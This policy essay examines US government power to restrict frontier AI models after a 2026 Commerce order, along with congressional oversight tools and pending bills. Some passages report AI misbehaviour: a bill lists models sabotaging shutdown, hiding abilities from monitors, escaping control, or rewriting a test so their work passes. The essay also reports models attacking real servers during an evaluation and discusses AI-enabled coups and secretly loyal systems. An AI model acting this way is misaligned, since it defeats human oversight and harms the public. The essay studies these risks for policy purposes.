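Officials could help one developer without breaking any published rule by reviewing its rival's model more slowly. The Center for American Progress imagines a president blocking one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family has invested. A delayed company would suspect favoritism, but it couldn't compare its treatment with its rival's because the review framework is secret.

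Nobody has shown that this has happened. OpenAI won Pentagon business just after Anthropic lost it, but a rival gains from almost any dispute between the government and a supplier, whatever officials intend. The June order raises a different concern because it followed a private warning to the Treasury secretary from Amazon, which CEPA describes as both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Rasser calls a system in which private, unvalidated corporate claims decide public outcomes "the very definition of capture". Amazon was right to report a flaw if it thought the flaw was serious, and its investment makes a hostile motive unlikely. But a company with no stake in the developer it reports may see that Amazon's warning worked and try the same thing to hurt a rival.

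The government could also use early access to favour a political party. The Center for American Progress points out that, under the current system, the administration could secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart. A model that finds software flaws would help a campaign secure its own computers, and a better general model would help it analyse voters and write advertisements. The other party could still use any model already on sale, which might limit the advantage. The developer would know about the arrangement and its staff might object, but the excluded party might not find out until after the vote.

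An agency could misuse early access too. The National Security Agency protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones. It could use a new model to find flaws in widely used software and keep some secret for its own hacking, leaving the public exposed. The government already decides whether to disclose flaws it finds by other means, so keeping one secret isn't necessarily improper. But a stronger model would find more flaws, and very few people outside the agency would know how many it had kept.

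The government might also decide that the best models are too useful to share. HSF Kramer describes the new policy as seeking "unfettered access to and control over AI" for the state while limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models. This description goes further than the evidence, since Commerce restored public access to Fable 5 within three weeks. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is stronger evidence of this risk, although he wanted to take a model for the military and never proposed denying it to everyone else.

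To keep a model for itself, the government would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power it doesn't clearly have. Developers would usually resist because they need customers to pay for their chips, but a large enough government contract could persuade them to agree. The public might then never learn that the model existed, and customers would have no loss to sue over.

### Denying models to other countries

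A president who can cut foreigners off from the best models can also bargain over restoring their access. The president can carry out a threat to withdraw a hosted model the same day, whereas a country that has bought American fighter jets can keep using them at least until it needs spare parts.

The United States has used another technology this way. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine and the country's access to American commercial satellite images while it was pressing Kyiv to negotiate with Russia. It restored both within days of Ukraine accepting a ceasefire proposal.

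The June order was a poor example of such bargaining, if it was one at all, because Lutnick made demands of Anthropic rather than foreign governments, and the order treated a bank in London the same as a bank in Moscow. CEPA still thinks foreign governments will remember it as proof that access to AI is a "foreign policy lever" that Washington can use alone and without warning.

The government could use this power more effectively against allies than against adversaries. Chinese customers, whom Anthropic's terms already exclude, have capable models of their own. Rasser notes that the frontier models American allies use are overwhelmingly American. An ally's hospitals and banks may have built their systems around one of them, so a threat to withdraw it would carry weight. The threat would be weaker each time, though, because customers who have lost a model once will keep a substitute ready.

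Denying models to other countries can also protect security, an argument that is more persuasive when the denial is narrowly targeted. For example, keeping Mythos 5 from a hostile intelligence service would give defenders more time to repair power stations and telephone networks. Washington might also ask allied governments to check who is using a model in their countries before it allows full access. That would be leverage too, but allies might accept it because they face many of the same attackers.

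A ban on everyone abroad is harder to justify on these grounds. According to CEPA, the British government had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, yet the June order covered British officials too. Defenders in allied countries lost a tool for finding and repairing flaws. Americans depend on software and suppliers in those countries, so an attacker who breaks into a Canadian company may well reach its customers in the United States.

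### Foreign staff and customers after June

The order shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers and the Canadian teams of Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued. Rasser reports that Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. HSF Kramer warned that other companies with international teams could face the same problem.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, which the firm presumes was meant to comply with the order. If Anthropic can sort users by nationality next time, Americans will keep their access, and the government can target particular countries instead of the whole world. But a ban that affects only foreigners will meet less resistance at home. American customers complained loudly in June because they had lost the models too. Foreigners abroad can't vote in American elections and have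 few constitutional claims in American courts, so an administration could keep them shut out for much longer with little political damage.

HSF Kramer advised businesses to review their supplier contracts and plan for suddenly losing a model they depend on. A second American supplier would be convenient, but the same administration could cut it off too. An open-weight model on the company's own machines would avoid that risk. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a company could choose a Chinese model to protect its access, even if it dislikes the Chinese government.

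Rasser wrote in July that allies were hedging against dependence on American technology and "routing around the United States". He thinks Washington's export decisions have become unpredictable and that allies increasingly see them as weapons. CEPA wrote that the episode had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Neither names a government that dropped an American model because of the June order or gives sales figures. Allies also had reasons to want their own AI industries well before June, including jobs and military independence. The order probably strengthened the case for leaving American suppliers, but it is too early to say how many customers have left because of it.

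Changing supplier is expensive, which helps American companies for now. A bank that has spent a year testing Claude won't replace it after an 18-day interruption if the next best model does the work less well, but it might well choose another supplier for its next system. American companies could lose future contracts this way, and officials who order a short ban may never connect those losses to their decision.

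### Who holds power over advanced AI

The larger fear is that people who control access to advanced AI could use it to entrench themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, sets out the argument. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running, so the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could fight, plan and administer well enough, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

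Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that obey only the leader, systems trained to have secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to dangerous abilities such as hacking or weapons design. A government's power over releases most directly affects exclusive access. If officials can use a model while the public can't, they and its developer have an advantage over everyone else, including the opposition, the press and perhaps Congress.

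A 30-day hold would give the government little advantage, because today's rival models are too close behind for a month's lead to help a president much in overturning an election. An indefinite hold would be more dangerous, as would a short one if models improved so quickly that a month's lead mattered a great deal. Repeated short holds could also amount to a permanent one, because the government would always have the next model before the public.

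The Pentagon dispute was partly about the same danger. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance could both help a government rule without its citizens' cooperation. In a January essay that Lin cites, Amodei called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A company's refusal to do such work limits the government only if its competitors also refuse. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". If he was right, Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of those uses but did little to stop the government from using other companies' models for them.

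Defenders of executive power reply that private companies concentrate power too. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Katsas made the point more calmly, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Voters can't remove Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman as they can a president, and both men's companies have their newest models before anyone else does.

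Davidson and colleagues count the heads of AI companies, along with heads of state and military leaders, among the people who might attempt a coup. If no government could inspect or stop a model, executives would answer mainly to their investors and competitors. One of them could keep a very capable model in-house and use it to gain money and influence. A rule about releases wouldn't help, because it wouldn't apply to an unreleased model.

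Neither a president nor a chief executive should decide alone who gets the most capable models. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful abilities among several independent groups, so that each can check the others. A government worried about hacking might give Congress's technical staff, the courts' security teams and both political parties early access on the same terms as the executive's chosen partners. More people could then leak or misuse the model, but a president who wanted to use it against an opponent would face people who had the same model and knew what it could do.

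## The tools Congress has for overseeing the executive

Congress gave the executive the export powers that the Commerce Department used in June 2026, so it can narrow them or take them back. It can set limits by statute, question officials, withhold funding, or vote to reject their actions. A vote to reject an order almost never works against a president who wants to keep it.

### Limits set in advance

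A statute can specify what officials must find before they restrict a model. Vague standards haven't restrained presidents much. The emergency-powers act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat", but judges have been very reluctant to question a president's finding that one exists. The same act's specific ban on blocking informational materials, however, helped stop Trump from banning TikTok in 2020. Since export law bars most court review, Congress would do better to write flat prohibitions, such as a ban on any order lasting more than 30 days without an outside test of the model. A developer could challenge a violation of that ban in court much more easily than it could argue that the risk was acceptable.

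Congress can also require officials to report each order, with the evidence for it, within a day or two. No such report followed the June order. Six days after it was issued, four House members were still relying on "publicly available accounts" to work out which law Commerce had used, according to the letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office. But a report only helps if somebody acts on it. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires both houses to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, and for decades Congress mostly ignored that duty.

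An expiry date ends a power unless Congress renews it, which gives critics a regular chance to bargain. In 2015 the approaching expiry of a Patriot Act surveillance provision helped critics end the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The provision itself lapsed in 2020. The 1979 export act lapsed in 2001, but presidents kept its controls running under the emergency-powers act for most of the next 17 years. A law that sets an expiry date for a power over AI models would therefore also need to stop presidents from using other laws to continue the controls.

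### Hearings, subpoenas and secret briefings

Officials usually attend hearings voluntarily, partly because the same members decide their budgets. If they refuse, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for testimony or documents. Subpoenas are hard to enforce against the executive. Congress can refer a defiant official for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026) doubts that Trump's department would act for a Democratic chair. Congress can also sue, but that can take so long that a frontier model would be obsolete before the official testified. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

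A committee would learn more quickly from the companies. Anthropic has Lutnick's letter and could describe the calls that preceded it, and Amazon has its own findings about Fable 5's safeguards. Neither company can refuse by invoking executive privilege, a president's claimed right to keep internal advice secret. Anthropic might welcome a subpoena, since it would then be answering a legal demand rather than starting another public dispute with the administration.

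The export law of 2018 also provides a tool that doesn't need a majority. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department must hand over information it obtains under the export regulations if the chair or the senior minority member of a relevant committee asks. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, used this power on 23 July to demand records about a loophole in chip controls. She could make a similar demand about the June order. The provision may not cover everything she wants, because it applies to information the department obtained under those regulations, and Amazon reportedly took its warning to the Treasury.

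Officials can brief a few members in secret on the most sensitive matters. The law on covert action lets a president limit notice to the Gang of Eight, the party leaders in each house and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. After the attacks of 2001, the Bush administration briefed a similarly small group on its warrantless surveillance programme. Senator Jay Rockefeller could do little more than write to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 and keep a copy of the letter, which said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate the programme without consulting staff.

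A senator told in a secret briefing that a model had crossed the NSA's classified threshold would have the same problem. Such briefings would be much more useful if each member could bring a cleared technical adviser and see the developer's reply alongside the government's evidence.

### Money

Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on a particular purpose. It usually attaches the ban to a larger bill that the president needs, which makes the ban hard to veto. From 2011, for example, it barred spending on moving prisoners from Guantanamo Bay to the United States, and President Obama never managed to close the prison.

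Congress would find it hard to stop a restriction order by cutting funding, because an order sent by letter costs almost nothing to issue. Cutting the budget of BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, could even prolong a ban, since a company that needs a licence can't export without one and there would be fewer staff to grant it. Congress would have to forbid Commerce to spend money on enforcing the order. Even then, a cautious company might keep its model offline, since the spending ban could lapse the next year and leave the company open to prosecution.

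Congress's control of funding is more useful for getting answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security has asked to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million (S&P Global, 2026). Members could refuse to approve the increase until the bureau publishes its standards for restricting models.

### *Chadha* and the 34 senators

Congress once had a simpler way to reverse executive decisions. From the 1930s, it wrote "legislative vetoes" into many laws, which let one or both houses cancel a decision without the president's signature. This made it easier for Congress to delegate broad powers, because it could undo any particular use of them.

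The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge let him remain, but the House of Representatives used a legislative veto to cancel that decision. The Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. It held that when Congress changes people's legal rights, both houses must pass the measure and present it to the president, who can veto it. Justice Byron White noted in dissent that nearly 200 statutes contained legislative vetoes.

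Congress replaced several legislative vetoes with joint resolutions of disapproval, which a president can veto. An override takes two thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A president can therefore keep an order with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives, and the president's party nearly always has that many.

An ordinary resolution may never reach the president to be vetoed, because 41 senators can usually prevent a final vote by refusing to end debate. The laws on arms sales, emergencies and regulations include fast-track procedures that avoid this obstacle, but the export law has none for rejecting a letter like Lutnick's.

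The president also has ten days, not counting Sundays, to consider a bill. Even if both houses had passed a resolution on 15 June, the first Monday after the order, Trump could have waited until 26 June to veto it. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

### The record of disapproval votes

Since the 1970s the executive has had to notify Congress of major arms sales, normally 30 days before approving them. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval but have never blocked a sale that way, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). They came closest in 1986, when both houses voted by large majorities against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him, 66 to 34.

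But Reagan had already dropped portable Stinger missiles from the sale to win over senators, so the threat of a vote had some effect. Khawam argues that most of the useful oversight happens even earlier. The State Department typically gives committees 20 to 40 days of confidential notice before the formal review period begins. If a senior member places a "hold" on a sale, the department generally waits and negotiates. No law requires this, and in February 2025 the Trump administration bypassed a hold on $8 billion of arms for Israel. A president can also declare an emergency and skip the review period, as Trump did for Saudi Arabia and others in 2019.

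The National Emergencies Act has a similar record. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Twelve Republican senators joined the Democrats, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. By the end of 2025 Congress had ended only one emergency by resolution, the one over Covid-19, and President Biden signed that resolution. House leaders can also prevent a vote. In March 2025 they did this for one of Trump's tariff emergencies by passing a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days, so the deadline that would have forced a vote could not arrive during the session.

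Congress had used the Congressional Review Act of 1996 to overturn 20 federal regulations by the end of 2024, but a president signed each resolution, usually to get rid of a predecessor's rule. When Congress rejected one of the Trump administration's rules on student loans in 2020, Trump vetoed the resolution and the override failed. The act also would not have applied in June, because it excludes rules that apply only to particular parties, and Lutnick wrote to a single company.

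In all three cases, disapproval works when the president is willing to accept it. A similar procedure for AI models would let a new president remove a predecessor's order with Congress's help and would make members vote in public, but it would not stop a determined president from punishing a developer.

### Orders that lapse unless Congress approves

Congress could instead make each restriction order expire after a set time unless both houses vote to continue it. This is consistent with *Chadha*, because the statute sets the expiry date and any extension goes to the president like other legislation. The table assumes that every member votes and that the vice president breaks a Senate tie in the president's favour.

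| Procedure | Votes that end an order | Votes that keep it |
|---|---|---|
| One-house veto (unconstitutional since 1983) | 51 senators or 218 representatives | 50 senators and 218 representatives |
| Disapproval, after a presidential veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 34 senators or 146 representatives |
| Lapse unless approved | 51 senators or 218 representatives | 50 senators and 218 representatives |

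An approval rule gives either house the same power over long-lasting orders that it had under the old one-house veto. The rule needs to guarantee a vote, because otherwise 41 senators could end an order by refusing to close debate.

Congress can require its own approval before an executive action is extended or takes effect. The Trade Act of 1974 lets a president impose a temporary import surcharge for 150 days, after which only an act of Congress can extend it. Under one frontier AI bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

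A justified order could lapse because Congress does nothing. Members might be away, or might prefer not to vote on a technical question. Before it lapsed, the president would have time to make the case publicly, and a developer with a real security problem could use those weeks to fix it. Presidents can also evade such deadlines. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally gives them 60 days to get approval for military hostilities, and in 2011 the Obama administration argued that bombing Libya did not amount to hostilities. An official who asks a company to delay a model, as the White House asked OpenAI, could similarly argue that there was no order to approve.

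### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply the arms-sale procedure to chip exports. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it after the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present.

Before licensing chips of that class for China, Russia and certain other countries, Commerce would have to give two committees 30 days' notice, or 60 during the summer recess. Congress could pass a joint resolution against the export in that time. For more powerful chips, the bill would require Commerce to refuse every licence, with no waiver. The bill would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until the administration had given Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China.

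White House AI adviser David Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority. Khawam finds the constitutional objection weak, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce and presidents control exports under laws that Congress passed. But he doubts that the bill would produce the informal cooperation that makes arms-sale review useful, because it is meant to constrain an administration that opposes it.

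The bill is a poor template for restriction orders because it limits the executive's power to permit exports. When the executive wants to permit a risky export, a 30-day wait keeps the chips in the country while members review the decision. If a restriction order had to wait 30 days, the model would stay on sale during the emergency, so Congress would have to let the order take effect first and review it afterwards. The bill's ban on licences for the most powerful chips has no counterpart for models either, because the worry there is mainly that officials will forbid too much.

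The bill does not appear to have advanced since January. Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* describes it as having passed the committee, and no floor vote has been reported. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. An earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

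### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has closely overseen a secret and dangerous technology before. In 1946 it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each house, with no more than five from either house belonging to the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee had its own staff with security clearances, and it also wrote nuclear legislation, which joint committees rarely do.

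Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could find problems themselves. In late 1960 some of them toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in some cases guarded by only one American sentry. The executive had known about these arrangements and tolerated them. The members pressed for better control, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. A similar committee for AI could have had its staff examine GPT-5.6 during the month when OpenAI was previewing it to officials.

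The committee lost its power partly because it enthusiastically promoted nuclear power while also being responsible for safety. By the 1970s environmental groups distrusted it and other committees resented its monopoly. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because the agency both promoted and regulated reactors. In January 1977 the House stripped the joint committee of its control over legislation, and Congress abolished it later that year.

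An AI committee could go the same way if its members came mostly from states where the developers employed many people, or if they came to see every restriction as helping China. Limiting members' terms and leaving other committees free to investigate would reduce this risk. An AI committee would also find it harder to get information. The government owned or controlled most of the nuclear programme, so one agency could tell the nuclear committee nearly everything. Private companies know far more about frontier models than BIS does, so an AI committee would need a legal right to question them directly.

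### What Congress did after June

Two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Congressman Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what the legal basis for the order was, whether other models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested them to the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They wanted answers by 26 June and suggested a classified meeting if necessary. No public reply has appeared.

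Congress got a few answers about the June order on 14 July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee to discuss his budget. No committee appears to have held a hearing devoted to the order. Kessler said the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order because an is-informed letter doesn't require it. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers had thought highly of Fable 5's original safeguards.

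An hour of questions at a budget hearing produced more information than the letter had. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that stayed outside the process in Trump's executive order, and that companies were now aware of this. His reply is the best public evidence that the voluntary review depends on a threat, because his bureau would carry the threat out. Kessler also expected public rules for the whole industry: "I think that's going to happen," he said (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

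On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent nine questions to six senior officials and asked for answers within 30 days (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In their letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), they asked how a company could rebut the evidence against its model. They also asked what law allowed officials to demand changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls, and how officials recorded such demands. That question bears on the fear that officials might secretly ask for political changes. The senators wrote that when the executive uses powers delegated by Congress, it must keep Congress "fully apprised", and they wanted a statute in the longer run.

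Two months later the framework was still secret, and two Democratic senators wrote again, this time about the industry's influence on it (Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a bipartisan letter from two senators urging Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyberattacks. But a letter has no legal force, and an administration can wait until the senators who sent it lose interest.

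### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) explains that they will then have subpoena power and decide which hearings to hold and which bills committees consider. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) adds that they can use spending negotiations and block the president's nominees. For instance, the senators who wrote in August could delay confirming a Commerce official until they get answers.

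Democrats have already begun preparing investigations of Commerce, but over chips rather than AI models. After press reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, they asked Commerce, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records on chip exports to China, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on 11 November. The next day the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) and the House Ways and Means Committee announced an investigation into how Commerce had approved Nvidia's sales. They suspect the department of being too lenient with Nvidia, while critics of the June order think it was too harsh on another company. Both complaints concern decisions that officials negotiated privately with a single firm, so the same investigators could reasonably look into both.

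The elections do much less to help Congress pass laws over Trump's objection. Writing the morning after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. On those early figures, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI bill within months and thinks Trump might sign it. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, stresses that the president keeps the veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, concludes that only light regulation is likely to survive it. To oversee restriction orders, Democrats may do best to attach conditions to a bill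 Trump wants.

### Objections to a role for Congress

Officials could act first in an emergency and Congress could review the order some weeks later. This would partly answer the objection, made by people who favour wide executive discretion, that Congress is too slow for an emergency that may last a weekend. Congress can be quick when members agree, as when it authorised the use of force within a week of the attacks of September 2001, but nobody should count on that in a dispute about software. An order that needs to last for months is no longer an emergency measure, and the president has time to explain it.

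Members of Congress may also leak secrets. In November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, who sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, revealed on television that American scientists were working on a far more powerful bomb, the hydrogen bomb. The lapse was serious, but the committee went on handling nuclear secrets for nearly three decades. The executive leaks too, and Lutnick's letter reached the press within days. Congress rarely needs the most dangerous details, such as the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard, to judge whether officials had enough evidence.

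The complaint about expertise is stronger. Most members couldn't interpret a test of a model's hacking ability, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Some members know the field well. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and Lieu studied computer science, which may be why their letter asked good questions. A small permanent staff would help more, because members lose elections and change committees. Congress also would not have to test models itself. Asking whether officials had tested the rival models that stayed on sale requires little technical knowledge.

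Partisanship is probably the most serious problem. Members may defend any order from their own president and attack any order from the other party's, whatever the evidence. They may also protect a company in their own state. The arms-sale and emergency votes show how reliably a president can find 34 loyal senators. But export controls have split Congress along party lines less than most subjects have, as the committee vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act and the June letter suggest. Congress can also give rights to the minority, as it did in the export law that Warren used. If the senior members of both parties receive the same evidence at the same time, the minority will know what to ask even if a majority that wants to protect the president refuses to hold a hearing.

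## The bills before Congress

On 23 July 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 returned, members of both parties introduced two House bills that would give the government statutory power to stop an AI model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut a model down after a serious incident. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department act before any harm occurred, but would bar the president from using other laws for the same purpose. Three other bills would make the government's testing centre permanent, require tests before launch, or ban the most capable systems.

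### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, one of the four House members who questioned Lutnick in June, sponsors H.R. 9917 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at market prices for cloud computing. It applies only if the company offers the system to others through a hosted service or similar connection and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exempt a new model such as Fable 5, which had earned nothing in the year before its launch. A court might instead count revenue from all of a company's large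 models, and Homeland Security could fix the gap because the bill requires it to update these definitions every year. A developer that only publishes open weights seems to fall outside the bill, which makes sense because it couldn't shut down other people's copies.

Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down completely. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days. Homeland Security's cyber agency, CISA, would write the detailed rules and would have to consider less drastic measures, such as slowing a model down or moving essential services to an earlier version.

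The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use the switch after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto the order. Four kinds of event count:

- The model sabotages an instruction to shut it down.
- The model hides an ability, intention or action from the systems that monitor it.
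- The model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The model escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

The bill sets minimum figures for deaths and damage, but it also covers a model escaping control, with no minimum harm. A coding assistant that rewrote a test to make its own work pass might therefore qualify. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

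But a dangerous ability alone would not be enough, and nothing that happens during structured testing counts. The text doesn't fit either the June dispute or OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face very well, though Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both. Amazon's researchers were apparently testing Fable 5 when they got around its safeguards, and nobody reported any damage. OpenAI's models attacked real servers, but they did so during an evaluation. The government could reply that the testing exemption ended when the models escaped, since the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment.

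An order could require a full shutdown or apply to a single account. The secretary could target accounts that seemed likely to violate the law or merely the company's terms of service, so officials could use an incident to cut off a customer they disliked. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations.

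The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill gives these rights only to the company, so a customer like Legion would still need another legal basis to sue. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report, gives Congress no vote and puts no time limit on the order.

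The bill also leaves the president's existing powers unchanged. The Commerce Department could still send another letter like the one in June, and might prefer to, because export law exempts it from most of the court review that Homeland Security would face.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that AI-safety groups praised the bill. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that voters want developers to have an off switch, but weaker evidence that they want Homeland Security to operate it.

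### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June, eight days before the Commerce order. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already brought Trahan a lot of criticism, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the six members behind the draft, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill on frontier models.

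The July bill overrides fewer state laws, but permanently. States could no longer set their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The bill also lacks the whistleblower protections that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* listed among the draft's frontier provisions, so an employee who exposes an improper demand from an official would have less protection.

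The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework. These developers would have to publish a report on each new model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments by the time it launched. They would also have to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.

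"Large" developers, those that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would need an outside organisation licensed by the government to assess, at least every six months, whether their precautions were good enough for the benefits of their models to outweigh the catastrophic risks. Penalties for breaking these rules could reach $1 million a day. Republican Scott Franklin, another sponsor, defended the tiers as a way to spare start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

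None of these rules requires government approval for a launch. Large developers would have to register before building or deploying a frontier model, but they would only have to give officials their ownership and contact details and pay a fee. The bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete registration.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. An order could apply only to certain categories of people, so Commerce could bar foreigners from using a model without having to call that use an export.

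The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger must come from the model providing new help with a cyber weapon or a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bill defines an "imminent" risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A secretary could plausibly apply that standard to any model good enough at building cyber weapons.

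The definition excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore couldn't rely on this exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers as its own, which Anthropic tried to show for Fable 5. The developer might still argue that help from a model already on sale is "publicly available", a phrase used elsewhere in the definition.

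The secretary would have to begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent for that. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer could ask for a hearing within the first 10 days, and the secretary would have to hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. The secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, but would also choose the hearing officer and make the final decision.

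A final order would need written reasons and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as new findings supported it. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

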